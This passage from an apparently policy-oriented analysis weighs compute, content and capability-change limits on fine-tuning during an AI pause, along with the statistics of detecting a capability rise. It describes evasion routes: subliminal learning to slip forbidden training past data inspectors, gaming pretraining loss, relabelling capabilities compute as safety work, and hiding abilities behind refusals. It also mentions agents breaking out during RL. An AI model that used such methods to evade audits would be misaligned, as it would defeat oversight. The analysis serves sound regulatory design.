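The list mainly guards against new methods. Scher and colleagues say that an unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The list does much less to limit the use of old methods on new material. DeepSeek published its method for training R1 in 2025, and if that method is on the list, a developer can use it on programming problems up to the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could leave RL off the list, but then nobody could use RL for large safety repairs either.

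The draft has no list of forbidden data or subjects, so any limit on content depends on how inspectors judge the data in each case. This is flexible, but developers can't tell in advance what inspectors will accept.

The exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and similar work depend on purpose, and medium-sized runs in these areas can get a presumption of approval. A separate article leaves research on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and other specific applications unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A program trained from scratch to read X-rays easily meets that condition, but a general-purpose chatbot fine-tuned on thousands of difficult diagnoses might not, because the training may also improve its reasoning in other areas.

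Neither the list nor the inspection of data applies to runs below 10²² FLOP, and the s1 run was a thousand times smaller than that. MIRI's version therefore lacks the main advantage of a content rule, which is the ability to stop small runs that have large effects. A pause aimed at a few frontier developers would not affect hobbyists, so it could apply the rule to runs of any size on those developers' largest models.

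### Dividing capabilities work from everything else

Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities, so they classify work by its effects. Any compute that improves capabilities counts toward the cap, even if it also helps safety. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally to support any of these. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

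*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, this should hold even if companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, mainly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and the public keeps access to models. If the boundary proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

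Two of their principles suit a cap on compute shares but not a limit on fine-tuning. First, they would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities work than miss some capabilities work. Under a cap, a mislabeled safety project uses up some of the company's capabilities allowance, but under a ban, the same mistake stops the project. Second, they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable when measuring a share of a company's total compute, but a fine-tuning rule that ignored small runs would miss models like s1.

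### Whether narrow training stays narrow

A rule that permits fine-tuning on some tasks and forbids it on others assumes that training on a permitted task won't make a model much better at the forbidden ones. Experiments on small open models give mixed support for that assumption.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, by RL on repeated attempts at a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same score. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, so the model had not simply memorised one answer. Most of the gain came from learning to present answers in a form that the grader could read,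 but 8.6 of the 37.6 points on MATH500 remain after correcting for format. That is still a large gain from one problem, and an inspector could not have predicted it by reading the entire dataset.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) even rewarded answers at random, so that the scoring carried no information. They trained a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded wrong ones. Such rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues suggested that RL was amplifying the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason by writing computer code. The share of its answers that contained code rose from 65% to over 90%.

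One objection is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, and the model reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases. It could not do this on a newer set of problems. The researchers then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, using correct rewards, random rewards (each answer had a 50% chance of a point) and inverted rewards (only wrong answers got a point). Only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

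*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination is not the whole explanation. Its training data is not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, and it attributes the effect partly to clipping, a standard feature of RL algorithms that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. With random rewards, clipping tends to concentrate a model's output on answers that were already likely, which helps if those answers are usually right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

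On either account, the training brought out something already in the model. If that was skill, a run that looks pointless can raise capability, but if it was memory, the score rose without any gain in capability. Frontier models that have already had a lot of RL probably have less left to bring out.

Transfer to other subjects matters more for a rule about tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models that did well in mathematics. Their "Transferability Index" compares a model's gain on other tasks with its gain in mathematics. Only some of the models had also improved at science questions, programming and planning. To find out why, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone by two methods. RL also improved it in other areas, but supervised fine-tuning often made it worse in them.

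This is good evidence for permitting supervised fine-tuning more readily than RL, and it weakens the case for permitting RL on harmless subjects. The s1 result fits less well, since s1 used supervised fine-tuning and improved on more than one benchmark. The outcome probably depends on the training examples as well as the method.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several disciplines worked better than any natural one, and single problems beat larger datasets. If a rule allowed training on mathematics but not on biology, a developer could therefore look for the mathematics problems that most improve performance in biology.

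Narrow training still differs from general training, because transfer between tasks is clearly incomplete. Recent gains at the frontier were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies did the most RL. A ban on RL for programming would probably slow progress in programming a good deal, but a model trained only on permitted tasks may still improve at others.

### Data with a hidden effect

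Someone who reads a dataset can also miss what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another version, the number sequences came from a model that earlier training had made malicious. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the copy still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for controls.

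The effect largely disappears when the two models have different base models, because it depends on both models encoding things in the same way. Models with the same starting parameters do, so training the second to imitate any output of the first, including numbers, pulls its parameters towards the first's. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step.

This condition is easy to meet during a pause, because base models are frozen and a developer's models will mostly be versions of the same few. A developer could fine-tune one version in a forbidden way, have it produce harmless-looking text and train the approved version on that text. An inspector who read every line of the text would find nothing wrong with it.

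It is uncertain whether this could transfer a useful skill. The experiments on language models transferred preferences and bad behaviour, not programming ability. Cloud and colleagues transferred some ability to recognise handwritten digits between small image networks without showing the second network any digits, but this required the first network's numerical outputs, not just text.

The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the fine-tuning shortcut described earlier. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, where researchers have found the effect most reliably. If the paper is right, a rule could require developers to train all of a model's parameters whenever they use machine-generated data. But the digit experiment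 produced the effect without LoRA, so relying on this rule alone would be unwise.

A better protection is to control which model writes the data:

> *A developer may train on machine-generated data only if the frozen baseline generated it, and must keep records that allow an inspector to reproduce a sample.*

The frozen baseline can't pass on a trait it doesn't have, but a developer can still teach the model something by choosing which of the baseline's answers to keep. The rule therefore has to cover selection too.

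### Safety work that also improves the model

Permitting safety work while forbidding capabilities work is difficult because developers don't do them separately. Kaplan describes a single RL stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. A company that wants to permit only the training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness has to separate it from the rest of that stage.

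The overlap goes back to the method's beginnings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 partly to make it more truthful and less toxic. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The fine-tuning succeeded as alignment work, and it also improved the product more than making the model over 100 times larger did. Yet the fine-tuned models did worse on some standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". The same fine-tuning run could count as a gain or a loss in capability, depending on the measure.

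Some repairs today are just as ambiguous. A model that stops cheating on programming tests is more honest, but it also has to learn to write working programs. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and more capable.

Other repairs can be separated from capability gains fairly well. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to forget knowledge useful for weapons. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. Simple refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests it already understands, should also add little capability. A drafter could list these two as permitted purposes with some confidence, and leave honesty, self-correction and long-horizon reliability for case-by-case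 approval.

How much this overlap matters depends on how much compute the exemption covers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing a fixed share to safety early, before anyone knows how productive the work will be, has little downside "unless safety work also advances capability". A pause that leaves safety compute unlimited also relies on safety work not advancing capability.

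The exempt category, safety work, is currently small. Anthropic estimated that it took about 6% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If a company with these proportions relabelled another 6% of its compute as safety work, its reported safety effort would double, while its reported capabilities work would fall only from 94% to 88%. A pause would greatly increase the incentive to do this, because whether work could go ahead would depend on its label. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify capabilities compute without explicit deception, since staff who want their projects approved will tend to describe them in the most favourable way.

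### Reading code, sampling projects and interviewing staff

An auditor of a content limit needs to examine the model's training material, the project's purpose, and the accounts of the people who did the work.

Auditors can read everything only if the dataset is small. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person needs about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, or two and a half years of full-time work. The rollouts in the example run described earlier come to 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would take one person about 4,000 years. Auditors will have to use software to screen most of the data and read only samples themselves. If 1% of the dataset is of a certain type, a random sample of 300 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one example of that type. If a developer hides 1,000 potent examples among a million harmless ones, the chance falls to 26%, and the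 auditor would need to read 3,000 examples to get back to 95%.

For RL, the tasks and scoring code are better to inspect than the rollouts because they are much shorter and determine what the model gets rewarded for. An auditor can also test the scoring code with made-up answers. If a grader for refusal training gives extra points for a correct program, the run also trains the model to code.

In Dean and Larsen's random sample of about 30 exempt projects, each project's chance of appearing is proportional to its compute. In their illustration of a company that has slowed down, exempt research takes 11% of compute, which is about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks if the company has 100,000 H100s. A disguised project of 10²³ FLOP would have about a 42% chance of appearing in the sample, which is a fair deterrent if the company reports every two weeks and the project continues. A project the size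 of s1 would appear about once in 18,000 reports. Sampling by compute almost always misses the small runs that a content limit is supposed to catch, so an auditor should draw a second sample in which every project has the same chance.

The company also writes the descriptions. Dean and Larsen's log links each research job to its code and datasets, so an auditor can compare the description with the work. They want companies to publish the reports through a channel with penalties for false statements, at first under California's AI transparency law and later perhaps in financial disclosures.

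Interviews can reveal intent, which rarely appears in code. MIRI's draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, with the researcher's own government allowed to watch. It would also track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, including asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking. There are few enough researchers to make interviews practical. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. Interviewing each of the 5,000 for an hour once a year would take no longer than reading the dataset of 100 million tokens.

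Somebody still has to decide borderline cases. MIRI's draft assigns them to a division of the technical body, which would answer researchers' questions about what is allowed and could move the boundary as methods change. These decisions require expertise that is scarce outside the companies, and competent people may well disagree about whether training a model to plan more carefully is safety work. Publishing the decisions would make later ones more consistent, but some of them would describe methods that the pause is meant to contain.

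Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle to an international version. Under MIRI's rules, a Chinese inspector would read an American company's training code, and vice versa. The draft requires supervision and access logs, and forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building. These rules protect a dataset of a hundred million tokens reasonably well, because nobody can memorise it, but not a training method, which an expert may be able to write down from memory that evening. Medical work also raises a privacy problem. MIRI's draft would exempt it, but inspectors would have to read the training data to confirm that the exemption applies, and that data may consist of patient records.

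## Choosing what to measure when capabilities may not rise

Arguments over what counts as safety work matter much less if a rule depends only on what a model can do after training. People want a pause because they fear what more capable models could do, and of the three limits, only a capability-change limit bounds capability directly. A compute ceiling allows the s1 run, and an inspector who read its thousand examples might well approve them as ordinary schoolwork. But testing the model would reveal the gain, because its score nearly doubled.

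A capability-change limit also stays equally strict as algorithms improve, while a compute cap loosens because developers need less compute for the same gain. The limit allows harmless work such as the malware-refusal training, which is legal at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and would be legal with a hundred times the compute. Auditors have to run the model, but they don't need to read the company's training code, which reduces the secrecy problem.

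All of this depends on a measure that rises when capability rises. The table shows how five candidates would probably respond to three ways of fine-tuning the same baseline:

| Measure | RL on programming | Fine-tuning on laboratory biology | RL to refuse malware requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | no change | no change | no change |
| Capability index | rises | hardly moves | hardly moves |
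| Task time horizon | rises | hardly moves | hardly moves |
| Cybersecurity tests | probably rise | no change | fall, although the skill remains |
| Biology tests | little change | rise | no change |

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

The measure companies discussed most in late 2026 was pretraining loss, shown in the first row. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many methods developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, pretraining loss tracks the process that capability comes from, and nobody has to guess in advance which abilities to test for.

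The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. According to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At the pace of OpenAI's progress since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months.

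Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well as loss falls.

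A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute ceiling because a developer with better algorithms reaches the limit sooner instead of getting more capability from the same compute. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a loss limit is much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Companies' pretraining losses are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to any specific danger that one could act on, it doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

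The first of these is mostly a matter of units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 1,800 with an average loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,170, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second model's loss per token is 28% lower. A regulator can give every company the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare a shared dataset for this fairly easily.

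Kaplan raised three objections for Anthropic on 4 December. The first is that loss misses what RL adds. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have almost the same loss but are 22 index points apart. The second is that a developer can game it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A developer could easily do something subtler, such as making a model give a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ to one correct token in every thousand. This would raise average loss by about 0.05, enough to conceal almost four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

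An auditor could find a trick like that by reading the training code, or by briefly training the model to see whether the loss drops suddenly. Other cases are harder to judge, because a company may have honest reasons for changes that could affect the loss, such as splitting text differently or training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards RL. The Rupture Brief quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's experience gives the warning some support, since its agents broke out during RL. Lorica adds that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

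### Qualified support from the AI Futures Project

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

Larsen and colleagues worry most about gaming, progress outside pretraining, and a software overhang of pretraining methods that companies invent but cannot yet use. To prevent the overhang, they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They still expect a net benefit, because an overhang is harmful overall only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and because companies can extend an incomplete standard.

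They are more pessimistic about fine-tuning. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the cap. If they are right, a pause that limits only loss could fail completely. Pachocki's essay also doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

### Why pretraining loss cannot bound fine-tuning

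Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before fine-tuning begins. Once a pause has frozen the base models, their loss stays the same no matter how much fine-tuning follows. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP on RL and report the same loss as before.

Measuring loss again after the fine-tuning would be misleading. RL trains a model to answer in particular ways, so the model usually gets worse at predicting text that somebody else wrote, and its loss can go up even as it becomes more capable.

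Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate so far of how much capability grows at a fixed loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on the same texts, corrected for differences in tokenization, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from that loss and the release date. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

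At the same loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have happened without better base models. Ivanov concludes that a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. At 6.9 points a year, scores would rise by about 14 points over a two-year pause, a little less than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

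Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers to the leading closed models, and it could understate or overstate progress under a cap. A cap would push more money and talent into RL than these developers put into it, so progress at fixed loss might speed up. But many open-weight models probably improved by learning from the outputs of closed models with better base models, and they would lose that source of improvement if the cap applied to everyone.

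Loss can still help an auditor notice if a developer quietly resumes pretraining during a fine-tuning pause and calls it fine-tuning, because the loss will probably fall.

### Capability indexes as limits

An index measures the finished model, so it registers the gains from RL that loss misses. With an index like Epoch AI's, a drafter could write the limit in a single line:

> *No fine-tuned version may score more than 3 points above the frozen baseline on the capability index.*

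At the recent frontier pace of about 15 points a year, this allows roughly ten weeks of progress in total.

An index can hide a large gain in one capability because it averages across benchmarks. Suppose it combines ten benchmarks of equal difficulty, all with a slope of 0.1, and the baseline scores 50% on each. The developer fine-tunes the model on laboratory biology, which raises the biology score to 75% and leaves the others unchanged. The average is now 52.5%, and the fitted ability rises by 10 × ln(0.525/0.475), or 1.0 point. On the biology benchmark alone, it would rise by 11 points. If the other nine scores each fell by 2.8 percentage points, the index wouldn't change. Fine-tuning often causes small losses like these on other tasks.

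A one-point rise is also well within the uncertainty of the score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two versions of one model are evaluated on the same tests, their scores share some of that error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score.

Some benchmarks are of little use for measuring changes in ability because they have become too easy. With a slope of 0.1, one extra point of ability adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50% but only half a point to a score of 95%. During a pause, test-makers mostly don't have to keep adding harder benchmarks, because models' capabilities aren't supposed to rise. A regulator can choose benchmarks on which the baseline model scores between 20% and 80% and keep using them. It should also fix each benchmark's difficulty and slope, because re-estimating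 them with new results could change an old model's ability score.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that regulators set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, then use an index to check whether progress has slowed enough and adjust the shares. An error of two or three points in the index matters little for this purpose because regulators can correct it in the next round, but under a hard limit it could force a company to discard a model.

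### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon puts capability into a unit that people understand. The evaluators collect tasks, mostly in software, and pay skilled people to do them to find out how long each one takes. They run the model on the same tasks and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified form, the fitted curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b is how quickly success declines with length. With b = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. If fine-tuning doubles the horizon, these figures rise to 89% and 50%. On one-minute tasks, the model goes from 99.6% to 99.8%, a difference nobody would notice.

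A time horizon estimate is reliable only if the test includes enough long tasks. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. That is about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the seven-month doubling time METR had reported earlier in 2025. The interval is so wide partly because the test had few tasks long enough to be hard for the model, and models have improved a good deal since.

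Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to prepare. For 50 tasks of 40 hours each, a single human attempt at every task takes 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person. A pause would at least give evaluators time to catch up with the models.

The time horizon would detect improvement on long programming projects, which make up much of AI research. It would not detect better knowledge of how to grow a virus, or improvement on tasks that take a person only minutes. It can also give different results from an index. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, whereas METR's horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. A fine-tuned model could plausibly exceed a limit set on one measure while staying within a limit set on the other.

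### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Evaluators test for dangerous abilities in three main ways. They ask the model questions about hazardous knowledge, as in the WMDP benchmark described earlier. They give the model tasks in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They also run uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another group attempts it without.

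Questions take the least time to administer, but a model can know how to do something without being able to help anyone do it. Simulated networks test the ability itself, but a company can build only a limited number, and once a model gets through the hardest one, the test can't show any further rise. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the real danger, but they can't use real weapons, and they are too slow and need too many volunteers to be run after every fine-tuning run.

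Models already score higher than human experts on some of these tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of practical laboratory questions correctly, twice the average of expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. A limit set at expert level on this test would have come too late, but a limit on any rise above the baseline can still work, because a score of 44% leaves plenty of room to measure an increase.

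When a model already has a dangerous capability, a capability-change limit stops that capability from growing but doesn't require anyone to make the model safer. Freezing a model like OpenAI's Astra, for instance, would preserve the cybersecurity risk that worried the company.

### One overall limit or a short list

The argument for limiting overall capability is that nobody knows which abilities to list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said in a comment Mowshowitz quoted that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. Pachocki admits that companies may not be testing for the next abilities to emerge. Training on one subject also improves performance on others, as the experiments with mathematics showed, so it could produce a dangerous ability that a list of four dangers omits.

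A short list permits much more than an overall limit. A hospital could have a model fine-tuned to diagnose rare diseases, and the model's scores on medical and general reasoning benchmarks could legally rise as long as it got no better at designing pathogens. Under an overall limit, those gains would count toward the same few points allowed for all other fine-tuning. An overall limit can even block a safety repair, such as teaching a model to check its own work, if the repair also raises the model's scores.

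Any such list has to include AI research, because a model that speeds it up can undermine every other limit. AI Futures Project suggests focusing the capability measure on risky abilities like this one. But the ability to do AI research is hard to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, even with the company's cooperation. AI research also overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming that a strict limit on it would rule out many of the improvements companies most want to sell.

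Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. A fine-tuning rule could follow the same pattern, with a tight tolerance on each of a few dangerous abilities and a looser one on the index:

> *No fine-tuned version may exceed the frozen baseline, beyond the stated tolerance, on any test of cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI research or evading monitoring. Its capability index may not rise by more than 5 points.*

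The first sentence would catch the biology model that the index misses, and the second would stop a broad advance that the four tests happen to miss. A tolerance of 5 points equals four months of progress at the recent pace, which should leave room for most repairs and narrow products.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself, since capability is only a proxy for it. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum, for instance 1% existential risk per month. A company could advance capabilities if it had strong evidence of safety. But a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run an 11% existential risk, and the estimate depends on judgement, so a company under pressure would dispute it. For a fine-tuning rule, a test score that two auditors can reproduce seems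 more practical.

### The model as it is, or as someone could modify it

Evaluators also have to decide which model they are testing. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. This wording closes a loophole in which a developer stops just short of the limit and leaves the last step to somebody else, but the summary doesn't define "easily."

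With a compute budget for the modification, one can see how much depends on the answer. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour, and the first excludes the work of Google's model in writing the examples:

| Modification allowed | Approximate cost | Model | AIME 2024 as it is | AIME 2024 after modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | $14 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (s1) | 27% | 50% |
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | DeepSeek-V3 base (R1-Zero) | 16% | over 70% |

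Most people would call the first modification easy. A company could easily make the second, but most individuals couldn't. If the rule counts the second modification as easy, then under that rule DeepSeek's base model already had R1-Zero's mathematical ability before anyone trained R1-Zero.

Counting what a model could do after modification can make a capability-change limit looser, even though it makes an outright ban stricter. Suppose the regulator measures what each version could do after 10²³ FLOP of modification. If a developer then trains something like R1-Zero, the measured capability does not rise much, because the baseline could have reached the same level.

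Testing a model only as it is leaves the original loophole open. A developer could teach a model a lot about computer intrusion, then train it to refuse questions on the subject. The model would score lower on an ordinary test, although a short fine-tuning run might remove the refusals. AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to reveal abilities that they hide in tests. This is one form of elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and extra training to find out the most a model can do.

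The drafter can require both measurements, comparing the fine-tuned model with the baseline each time. The first compares the models as customers would get them. For the second, an auditor modifies both models with the same data, methods and compute, perhaps 10²¹ FLOP, which costs about $1,400, and then compares them. A rise above the baseline on either measurement breaks the rule. The second matters most when a model's weights are public or poorly protected, because anyone with a copy can modify it. If the weights are secure and customers can't fine-tune the model, the first is a better guide to what the public can do with it today, and the second to what the company or a thief could do.

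The bill's other list of forbidden traits shows the danger of a vaguer standard. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, including the capacity to automate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Yet the sponsors' own press release says current models can automate such research and hack into computers, another of the six. Reason concludes the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. A limit on change from a frozen baseline avoids outlawing existing models, and a developer can check compliance by running the tests.

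## Deciding whether a measured capability has risen

A model and its fine-tuned successor will almost never get the same score, even if fine-tuning hasn't changed the model's capability, because models answer with some randomness and a test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Nobody can apply a rule that capability "may not rise" until its drafter has chosen a baseline, a tolerance, and which side loses when the evidence is unclear (the burden of proof).

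### How much of a difference is luck

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of this score, the typical size of the error due to luck, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the evaluator gives the successor a different set of 500 questions, both scores contain this error, and their difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. A successor that is no more capable could easily score two points higher by luck, which is the full tolerance in the example rule given earlier.

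Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their results correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.1 × √(1 − 0.8), or 1.4 points. At that correlation, the models get different results on only about 48 of the 500 questions. If the capability hasn't changed, each model is right on about 24 of these and wrong on the rest. After a true rise of two points, the average split is 29 to 19, which also happens occasionally by chance.

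An evaluator might accept a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged model (a one-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of catching a true two-point rise. This takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 questions

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 500 questions, the evaluator would catch the rise only 42% of the time. With separate questions for each model, the test would need about 7,400.

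The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, which evaluators can check by comparing the two sets of answers. It is probably lower for long tasks, where a small early difference can change the steps that follow. Asking each question several times and averaging removes some of the randomness, but it can't make up for a small set of questions, because the fine-tuning may have helped with those questions more than with others.

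Evaluators can write 1,500 short questions, but nobody has 1,500 programming projects that would each take a person a week. With 50 such projects and the same assumptions, the standard error is 4.4 points. The smallest rise an evaluator can detect four times in five is then about 11 points, so a two-point tolerance on such a test has little meaning.

### Who has to prove what

A regulator can apply a two-point tolerance in three ways. It can compare the scores directly and fail any model that is more than two points up. It can fail a model only when it is 95% confident that the true rise exceeds two points, which on 500 shared questions takes a measured rise of 4.3 points. Or it can make the developer show with 95% confidence that the true rise is below two points, in which case the new model has to score 0.3 points *below* the baseline. The table gives the chance that each version of the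 rule allows a model:

| True change | Direct comparison | Regulator must prove a rise above 2 points | Developer must prove the rise is below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | over 99% | 42% |
| +2 points | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| +4 points | 7% | 58% | under 1% |

The wording "may not score more than two points above the baseline" leaves open whether the regulator must prove that the true rise exceeds two points or the developer must prove that it doesn't. A model that has improved by twice the tolerance usually passes if the burden is on the regulator, while even an unchanged model usually fails if it is on the developer. Under the developer's burden, an unchanged model passes four times in five only if the tolerance is at least about 3.4 points on a 500-question test, or two points on a 1,500-question test.

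The burden of proof also affects the quality of the tests. A developer that has to prove there was no rise wants a large, precise test and might well pay for one, but it is better off with a small, noisy test if the regulator has to prove a rise.

In two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the evidence fell between these standards. In May, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again called the risk low, this time for the company's July models, but found it plausible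 that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A plausible crossing is a breach if the developer has the burden of proof, but not if the regulator has it.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer should have to show that there was no rise, because missing a real one does more harm than delaying a repair. For a broad index, where a small rise matters less, it seems reasonable to leave it to the regulator to show that there was one.

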